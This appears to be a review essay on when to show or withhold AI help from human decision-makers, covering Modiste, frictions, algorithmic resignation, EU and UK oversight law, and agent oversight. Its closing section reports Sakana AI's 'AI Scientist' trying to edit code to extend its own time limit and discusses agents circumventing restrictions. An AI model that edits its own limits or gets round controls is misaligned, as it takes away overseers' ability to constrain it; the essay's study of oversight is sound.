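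This shows that Modiste can learn within 100 images which help works on which kind of case. It is weaker evidence for personalisation, because the corruption made the same help best for nearly everyone: none for birds, the model for deer and cats, and other people's labels for horses and frogs. A single policy with those three rules would have suited the whole group. The shared policy in the experiment lost because it had not learned those rules well enough, so its loss is little evidence of differences between people.

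The exam questions left more room for such differences. Fifty people each answered 60 questions on elementary mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy. Their help came from text-davinci-003, a 2022 language model that correctly answered 87% to 91% of the questions in three of the topics. It was right on only 29% in mathematics, because the researchers had deliberately lowered its accuracy there. People using either version of Modiste did better than people working alone (p < 0.01), but no better than people who always saw the language model. Their results varied less from person to person, though, and Modiste learned to hide the model on mathematics questions for some people who were strong in that subject.

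Most participants did better with the model than without it, which leaves a policy little to improve. Participants learned after each question whether the model had been right, which may explain why it did so little damage despite being wrong on 71% of the mathematics questions. One participant reported deliberately not agreeing with it on mathematics while relying on it heavily for everything else, and people who can do this are already applying the policy themselves.

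### When the model is better at everything

Better models shrink the gain further. Suppose a new model lowers the first invented person's error in mathematics from 0.4 to 0.15 when they have its help. Always showing the model now gives an overall error of 0.175, the same as choosing by topic, so the best policy is a fixed one and any time spent exploring is wasted.

A model that is more accurate than a person can still make that person's decisions worse, so the choice to show it should depend on the person's error *with* the model. Ben, from the earlier example, scored 75 alone but only 68 with an AI that scored 80. Modiste would learn to hide the AI from him, which would bring him back to 75. It could never reach the AI's 80, because the person always makes the final decision. On the exam questions, people who more often agreed with correct help and rejected incorrect help tended to make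 fewer errors under the learned policy (correlations of −0.47 and −0.59 for the two versions). Part of that correlation is built in, since agreeing with a correct answer means giving one.

A larger experiment by economists suggests that who makes the final decision can matter more than what help they see. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had people judge whether statements were true, with an AI estimating the probability that each was. When people decided every case and saw the AI's probability, they were right 72.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. When the AI's probability was hidden from people on those remaining cases, accuracy was 74.7%, a difference that could be chance. People had been overruling confident AI judgments because they gave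 too much weight to what they had found out themselves.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what tailoring the rules to individuals would add, using data from 1,501 people. They grouped participants by traits such as accuracy on the first few statements, and found that separate rules for each group would not substantially improve accuracy. Small adjustments near the best common policy change the result very little. The study covered one task with one form of AI help, and people may differ more across exam subjects than in checking facts. But its sample is far larger than Modiste's five to ten people per condition, and its results suggest, unlike Modiste's, that tailoring adds little. For a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best division of labour would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

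Modiste needs immediate feedback on whether an answer was right, but a radiologist may wait months for a biopsy or never hear what happened to the patient. Someone also has to list the forms of help in advance, and the longer the list, the longer Modiste takes to learn which one to show. In simulations with five forms of help on images, LinUCB still had an error rate of 0.34 after 250 cases, compared with 0.11 for nearest neighbours.

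### Skill and effort

Modiste estimates the person's error rates as if they were fixed, but help can change them. Suppose the invented person, who gets half of all biology questions wrong alone and a fifth with the model, could cut their unaided error rate to 0.1 by working through 100 questions without it. They would make 30 more mistakes during this practice than they would with the model. Afterwards, they would make one fewer mistake in every ten questions than with the model, which would make up for the extra mistakes after another 300 questions. A policy that minimises the error on each question would show the model every time, so it would never gather evidence that practice helps.

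Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put later learning into the reward:

reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without help

At λ = 0 only the current answer counts, as in Modiste, and at λ = 1 only the later, unaided answer counts. Buçinca and colleagues had participants choose between two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wants to become more flexible. The policy could give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. They collected data from 142 people who received these forms of help at random, and used it to estimate the long-run value of each form in each of 64 situations. A situation combined the concept in question, the person's knowledge,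 whether the AI was right, and the person's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking.

In experiments with 316 and 964 people, policies built for accuracy reliably improved accuracy and produced complementarity. Policies built for learning taught people more than the accuracy policies did only in the smaller experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this limited effect to a weak signal and the lack of any form of help that reliably teaches. For instance, the button was meant to make people curious, but those with a low need for cognition seldom pressed it.

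The accuracy gains would likely be smaller in practice, because the policy used information about whether each AI recommendation was correct, so it could always identify bad advice and withhold it. No working system can do this with certainty, and Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the simplification is unrealistic. The study also can't show whether skills grow or fade over months of work, because participants took the unaided test in the same short session.

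People also put in less effort when the AI sounds sure. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it rated true and false equally likely. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this reduced accuracy only slightly, and saving effort on easy cases is sensible. Bainbridge's longer-term worry is that people lose practice, which an experiment with a few dozen statements could not detect.

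### What happens when everyone uses the same source

A policy can also serve each person well without improving what people know as a group. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, explored this with simulations based on a puzzle that Alan Rogers described in 1988. In a changing world, a person can find out what works by trial and error or copy someone else, which takes less effort but may give out-of-date information. Copying is the better choice only while enough others are learning first-hand. Copiers therefore multiply until copying is no better than trial and error, and by then the population is no better informed than if nobody could copy.

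Collins and colleagues added an AI that learns from the whole population and that anyone can consult for free. With their settings, about 58% of the population knew what currently worked, exactly the same share as without the AI. They then made the AI unavailable whenever a person had a better chance of success by learning alone, which is close to what a decision support policy does. People used the AI much less, but the share who knew what worked stayed the same.

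What did help was checking. In this version people consult the AI, and if its answer is bad they find out for themselves. Their chance of success is

1 − (1 − AI's chance) × (1 − own chance)

Trial and error works about 63% of the time in the simulation, so with an AI that is right 58% of the time, the formula gives a success rate of 84%. But the formula assumes that people notice every bad answer. If they noticed only 44% of them, as the experts in the teaching-video study did, the rate would be about 70%, even if they never mistook a good answer for a bad one.

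Collins and colleagues also simulated skill loss. Each time people learned from the AI, their own ability to learn fell by 10%, so seven uses roughly halved it. The population ended up knowing less than with checking alone. When people could also learn from one another, which carried a larger penalty but didn't reduce their ability to learn, they gradually moved away from the AI and knowledge stayed high. The 10% is an assumption, so the simulation can show how such a decline would spread but not whether it is happening.

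The more pessimistic results also depend on the AI knowing only what people already know. When the simulated AI could learn directly from the world, using few resources and with a high success rate, the population became substantially better informed, whether or not people checked. AI systems that test their code or learn by self-play already do some of this direct learning.

### Beliefs without an answer key

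All these methods score answers as right or wrong, but much of what people ask a chatbot can't be scored that way. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe how someone can take on a belief from an AI system. In their account, this happens when the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI said, then reasons or acts on it, and continues to be guided by it.

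In one of their examples, a user asks for help wording a message to a partner about something the partner did. If the chatbot only improves the phrasing, the user has handed over a writing task. But the chatbot may also call the partner inconsiderate, leading the user to start an argument and read later incidents as further signs of disrespect. This would still count as successful help under a policy that scored only the wording.

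The three conditions also fit much of ordinary learning. A student who accepts a teacher's account of evolution, uses it in an exam and still believes it ten years later meets all of them. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI generates or frames the belief, whereas human testimony passes on a belief that somebody already holds, but good teachers frame things too. Their distinction between delegation and offloading is more useful. People delegate research when they ask for the arguments on both sides of a policy and then decide, but they offload a belief when they hold it mainly because the AI endorsed it. The difference is whether they have their own reasons for the view, which researchers could test by asking them to defend it weeks later without the chatbot. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so how often people offload beliefs is unknown.

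To notice any of this, a system would need to know more about its user than an error rate per topic. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, a perspective article with Bhatt among its lead authors, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) call for "thought partners" that explicitly model a user's goals, knowledge, possibly false beliefs, and limits of time and attention. They also want people to be able to understand the system, and both to share an accurate picture of the world. A tutor with such a model could distinguish a student who misread a biology question from one who misunderstands natural selection, and give the first a nudge and the second an explanation, whereas Modiste would treat the two errors as identical. But 60 answers are barely enough to estimate a handful of error rates, so a system that inferred beliefs and goals from them would have to rely heavily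 on prior assumptions about how people think, and it would misjudge users who don't fit those assumptions.

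## When to withhold AI help, and what people can oversee

Modiste can learn to hide a model from someone the model misleads, but only after that person has made mistakes with it. An organisation can also decide beforehand that its staff should do some work without AI help, and build those limits into its software instead of punishing misuse afterwards. Bhatt and Sargeant (2024) proposed this approach, called algorithmic resignation, in *When Should Algorithms Resign?*

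### From a trigger to a rule

The decision to limit AI help may depend on the system's performance, the user's expertise, or the legal and social setting, such as a profession's rules of conduct. Software can hide a prediction when the model is very unsure or the case is unlike its training data, much as D-CP does when it defers. Expertise matters because junior doctors, for example, may gain more from AI help than senior ones. Limits can range from a disclaimer to blocked access.

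A law firm might withhold AI help because its lawyers have a duty to give clients competent advice. Bhatt and Sargeant suggest that the firm might allow ChatGPT for internal research but not for dealings with clients, and for paralegals' routine tasks but not for attorneys' legal advice. To enforce this in software, the firm would have to assign a role to every account and a category to every request. A paralegal who asked for a summary of a filing would get one, while an attorney who asked whether a client should settle would get only general legal information. The restriction is hard to enforce, though, because an attorney who can't ask whether late delivery ends a client's contract can still ask for a summary of cases in which late delivery ended similar contracts.

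Bhatt and Sargeant argue that resignation has financial, reputational and legal benefits. It should prevent costly errors from overreliance and restrain employees whose reasons for using AI differ from their employer's. It also shows the public that the organisation is acting in good faith, prepares the organisation for regulation and lowers the risk of lawsuits. The paper is a proposal and reports no trial, so these benefits have not been measured.

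The financial argument works only where people do better without the AI, and an organisation may not know where they do. Ana scores 84 with the AI and Ben scores 68, and each scores 75 alone. In a firm with equal numbers of Anas and Bens, blocking the AI for everyone would lower the average from 76 to 75, while blocking it only for the Bens would raise it to 79.5. But the firm would need about 650 of Ben's decisions with the AI and 650 without it, all with known right answers, to distinguish his 68 from his 75 at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Pooling everyone's decisions would be quicker, but the average wouldn't show the difference between Ana and Ben.

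### What the law requires of the person

Part of the legal case rests on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. As Bhatt and Sargeant read it, a decision still counts as solely automated if the person involved cannot influence how the system's output affects the outcome. A loan refusal would still count, for example, if the loan officer had to click "confirm" and had no power to change it. If the software withholds the recommendation, the officer has to make the decision.

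The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Under the Act's current text on human oversight, on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular situation. Awareness is a modest requirement, since a reviewer can know about automation bias and still miss half the errors. The article also leaves the choice not to use the system to the individual overseer, whereas under resignation the organisation makes that choice.

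These duties do not apply yet. An amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets their start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The listed uses, whose original date was 2 August 2026, include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Systems already in use by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

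### Friction, the milder option

Where blocking AI use would be too strong, Bhatt and Sargeant suggest discouraging it instead. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024, with Bhatt as last author) tested one way to do this. It added frictions, which are deliberate obstacles that make AI output slower or harder to reach and prompt the person to think about the task first.

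They recruited 100 people, who took a 20-question quiz and then answered 40 more questions, ten on each of four topics. In the baseline group, one click on a button revealed a language model's answer. In the friction group, people who had beaten the model's average on a topic in the quiz met a second button. Beside it was a message comparing the two scores, for example three out of ten for the model and four out of ten for the user, and asking whether they really wanted to see the prediction. (The paper's formula has this comparison the wrong way round, but the text and the sample screen make the rule clear.)

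| Topic | Model's accuracy | People who got the friction (of 53) | Accuracy, baseline group | Accuracy, friction group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 30% | 42 | 40% | 46% |
| Mathematics | 30% | 49 | 67% | 66% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | 90% | 0 | 67% | 67% |

The friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often on all four topics, and accuracy did not change significantly on any. The drop in biology was surprising, because nobody got a friction there and the model was far better than the participants. Anyone who always followed it in biology would have scored about 90%. Collins and colleagues suggest that people generalised from the messages about other topics. The friction group gave lower estimates of the model's accuracy in every subject and higher estimates of their own, although many of these differences were small relative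 to the error margins.

A click shows only that someone looked at the answer, but the abstract presents the fall in clicks as a fall in overreliance. Some participants said they had clicked out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had. Participants gave only a final answer, so the study doesn't show how often they followed bad advice. The friction also combined an extra click with information about who was better, and the baseline group got neither. The information alone might have had the same effect.

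The quiz was also too short to measure expertise well. Each topic had five questions with four options each, so someone guessing at random had a 37% chance of getting at least two right, which was enough to be told that they beat the model at foreign policy. The model dates from 2022, and the researchers had weakened it further on some topics. Few people would outscore a current model on such a quiz, so hardly anyone would get the friction under the same rule.

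### Who ends up with the uncertain cases

Withholding help can also be unfair to the people the decisions affect. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), again with Bhatt as last author, examines this problem under UK law. It compares hiding uncertain predictions from the decision-maker with showing them under a yellow warning flag, and it counts algorithmic resignation as a form of hiding.

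Both designs need a cut-off for uncertainty, and the paper measures uncertainty by entropy. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p*,

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when the model is certain. A lender with a cut-off of 0.72 would hide every prediction between 20% and 80%.

The rule does not refer to any group, but models tend to be less certain about people who are underrepresented in their training data. In the paper's hypothetical credit example, applicants from such groups go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. Some of that uncertainty may be a mistake. Suppose the model gives a 75% chance of repayment to applicants from one group, 90% of whom actually repay. A correct estimate would have an entropy of 0.47, low enough for them to get the same process as everyone else. The lender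 could have fixed the error that sends them to manual review.

The other case study concerns a judge who sees a prediction of whether someone will reoffend. The objection to withholding the prediction is weaker here, because an unaided judge is the constitutional norm and whether a defendant loses anything depends on how well the judge decides alone. But public bodies have an extra duty to look for bias. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check its facial recognition software for bias, and did not require proof that the software was biased.

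Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding AI help will be hard to justify when less harmful options exist, such as recalibrating the model or using a flag. They prefer the flag because everyone then goes through the same process and the decision-maker keeps the information. Bhatt and Sargeant wrote in 2024 that showing people uncertain predictions would probably make their decisions worse, but in the newer paper they and their colleagues call the assumption that unaided judgment is better in such cases "frequently unwarranted".

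The preference is a legal one, and the paper leaves open whether flags lead to better decisions. Flags could make some decisions worse. If a model tentatively predicts that an applicant will repay, a lender who sees the flag may refuse the loan out of prejudice or dislike of uncertainty. Sargeant and colleagues cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most human overrides were either no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. They attribute these overrides to lenders, but the research was on bail judges, so it bears more directly on the sentencing case. The D-CP study also provides evidence for hiding bad predictions, because people did worse with a misleading list than with no list. Collins and colleagues' experiment can't settle the matter, because its friction depended on the user's expertise and not on the model's uncertainty.

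Under a 2025 act, UK data protection law now allows most solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards such as a right to contest them. The safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved, a phrase the law does not yet define clearly. A firm could therefore add a reviewer who clicks past every flag and claim to be exempt. To prevent this, Sargeant and colleagues want logs to record the model's uncertainty, whether a flag appeared, whether the reviewer agreed, and why. They think requiring reasons is probably the strongest protection against rubber-stamping, but don't yet know which kinds of record improve decisions.

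### People on call

AI agents create more of these nominal roles. In *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, a March 2026 essay in *Noema* magazine, Bhatt argues that agents need people as sensors, verifiers and bearers of liability. For example, an insurer's agent asks a driver to photograph a dented car. A hiring agent ranks the candidates and asks a manager to approve its first choice, and the manager then faces any discrimination claim. Bhatt distinguishes being "in the loop", as when a clinician exercises authority by signing off a treatment plan, from being "on call", as when an agent sends a clinician to check for a fever and the clinician only supplies the reading.

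Ordinary AI systems can put people in the same position. One system in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues, 2025) films people over 65 doing exercises and reports on their physical risk. A physiotherapist checks the animation the software makes from the video and can ask for a new recording, but nobody reviews the risk report.

Bhatt wants agents to log every request they make to a person, including the recipient, the question and what the agent did with the answer, and he proposes hourly caps on requests. He thinks people profiled by someone else's agent should be told what it inferred and from where, and be able to correct or delete it. In one of his examples, an agent phones its user's mother for a Social Security number because she answers faster than the user does. When an agent asks for confirmation in order to shift responsibility, he wants its developer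 to stay liable, not the person who clicked "yes". Courts may disagree. Bhatt and Sargeant's 2024 paper describes a California case in which jurors cleared Tesla's Autopilot of blame for a fatal crash because drivers had been told to keep full control.

The essay also exposes a weakness in learning to defer. Bhatt writes that asking a person is almost always the safest option for an agent, while nobody fully counts what it costs the person. The losses behind learning to defer and D-CP count the person's errors but not their time. If a model is right on 60% of some kind of case and a person on 62%, the standard rule hands over every one, although it takes 50 requests to gain one correct answer. With a price *c* on each request, the rule becomes

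defer only if (person's chance of being right − model's chance) ≥ *c*

If the penalty for deferring were 0.05, the model would decide those cases itself. The 62% may not last either, because a moderator who receives too many flagged posts may start approving them by default.

Capping the number of questions an agent may ask is cruder than attaching a penalty to each one. An agent limited to ten questions an hour can use them all on trivial matters and then face a dangerous decision, and the essay doesn't explain whether it should then stop or go ahead without asking. A penalty that depended on the stakes would handle this better, but someone would have to set it.

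Bhatt also thinks that marketplaces where AI agents hire people for small physical tasks threaten algorithmic resignation, which assumes that people can choose to withhold AI help or their own cooperation. If one person refuses a request, it can go to someone who charges less or is more compliant. He therefore wants these workers to know when an agent is directing them, to have a minimum pay rate, and to be able to refuse unsafe or intrusive tasks.

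### What an overseer needs

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) say that real oversight of agents requires people to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, control how it works, and step in before a failure does damage. A pause button is of little use to overseers who can't tell when to press it, but Passi and Singh argue that developers concentrate on letting people step in because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

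Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how a check of the final result can miss an error. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed because it fell within the accepted range. Under Ibrahim and colleagues' outcome-based definition, relying on this result would be appropriate, even though the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer for the next set of flies.

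Checking every step is not a realistic alternative. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce two city names, and the 7,230-word log would take perhaps half an hour to read. Passi and Singh want developers to let users click on part of an output and see the steps behind it. They also want organisations that use agents to give overseers time, training and the authority to halt the work. They think oversight requires some friction, and that the difficulty is deciding where to put it.

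Responsibility is harder to assign than Bhatt's rule on liability suggests. If a hospital gives a nurse thirty seconds to check each alert, the developer can't change that. Passi and Singh's division between those who build agents and those who deploy them fits such cases better, though it also lets each side blame the other.

Jorgensen and colleagues created Fabric, a repository that shows how organisations currently arrange oversight of AI. They interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in use and sorted the systems by how much a person could affect the final output.

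| Arrangement | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's output is final | 4 | Physical risk reports for people over 65 |
| The AI settles some cases and a person the rest | 4 | Insurance claims |
| A person must approve the output | 5 | Loan applications |
| A person leads and may use the output | 7 | Reading CT scans |

The insurance system is a working example of deferral. It automatically rejects simple claims when its confidence in the rejection is high enough, and sends all other claims to an analyst, so it never approves a claim on its own. Customers can appeal its rejections. The number of officers who must review a loan application depends on factors such as the loan's size, which is one way to match human effort to the stakes.

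All four systems with no human check on the final output were subject to regulation, so regulation does not guarantee that a person can change the result. Most of the practitioners could not name any best-practice guidelines for governing AI. Jorgensen and colleagues recruited participants partly through personal networks, and organisations that are proud of their oversight may have been more willing to take part. The interviews cover who is supposed to decide, but not how often reviewers catch errors, and the paper draws no conclusion about whether the oversight works.

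### Keeping a system within its limits

Resignation also depends on the restriction holding. Staff can get around it. For example, an attorney whose firm blocks a chatbot can open another one on a phone. An agent may get around it too. Passi and Singh recount that when Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", a system for automating research, hit a time limit on its experiments, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

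Telling an agent not to act is therefore a weak form of resignation if the agent can run code and browse the web. It is safer to withhold the password or the network connection, and to keep the controls where the agent can't edit them. But an agent without the password also can't do the harmless tasks that need it.
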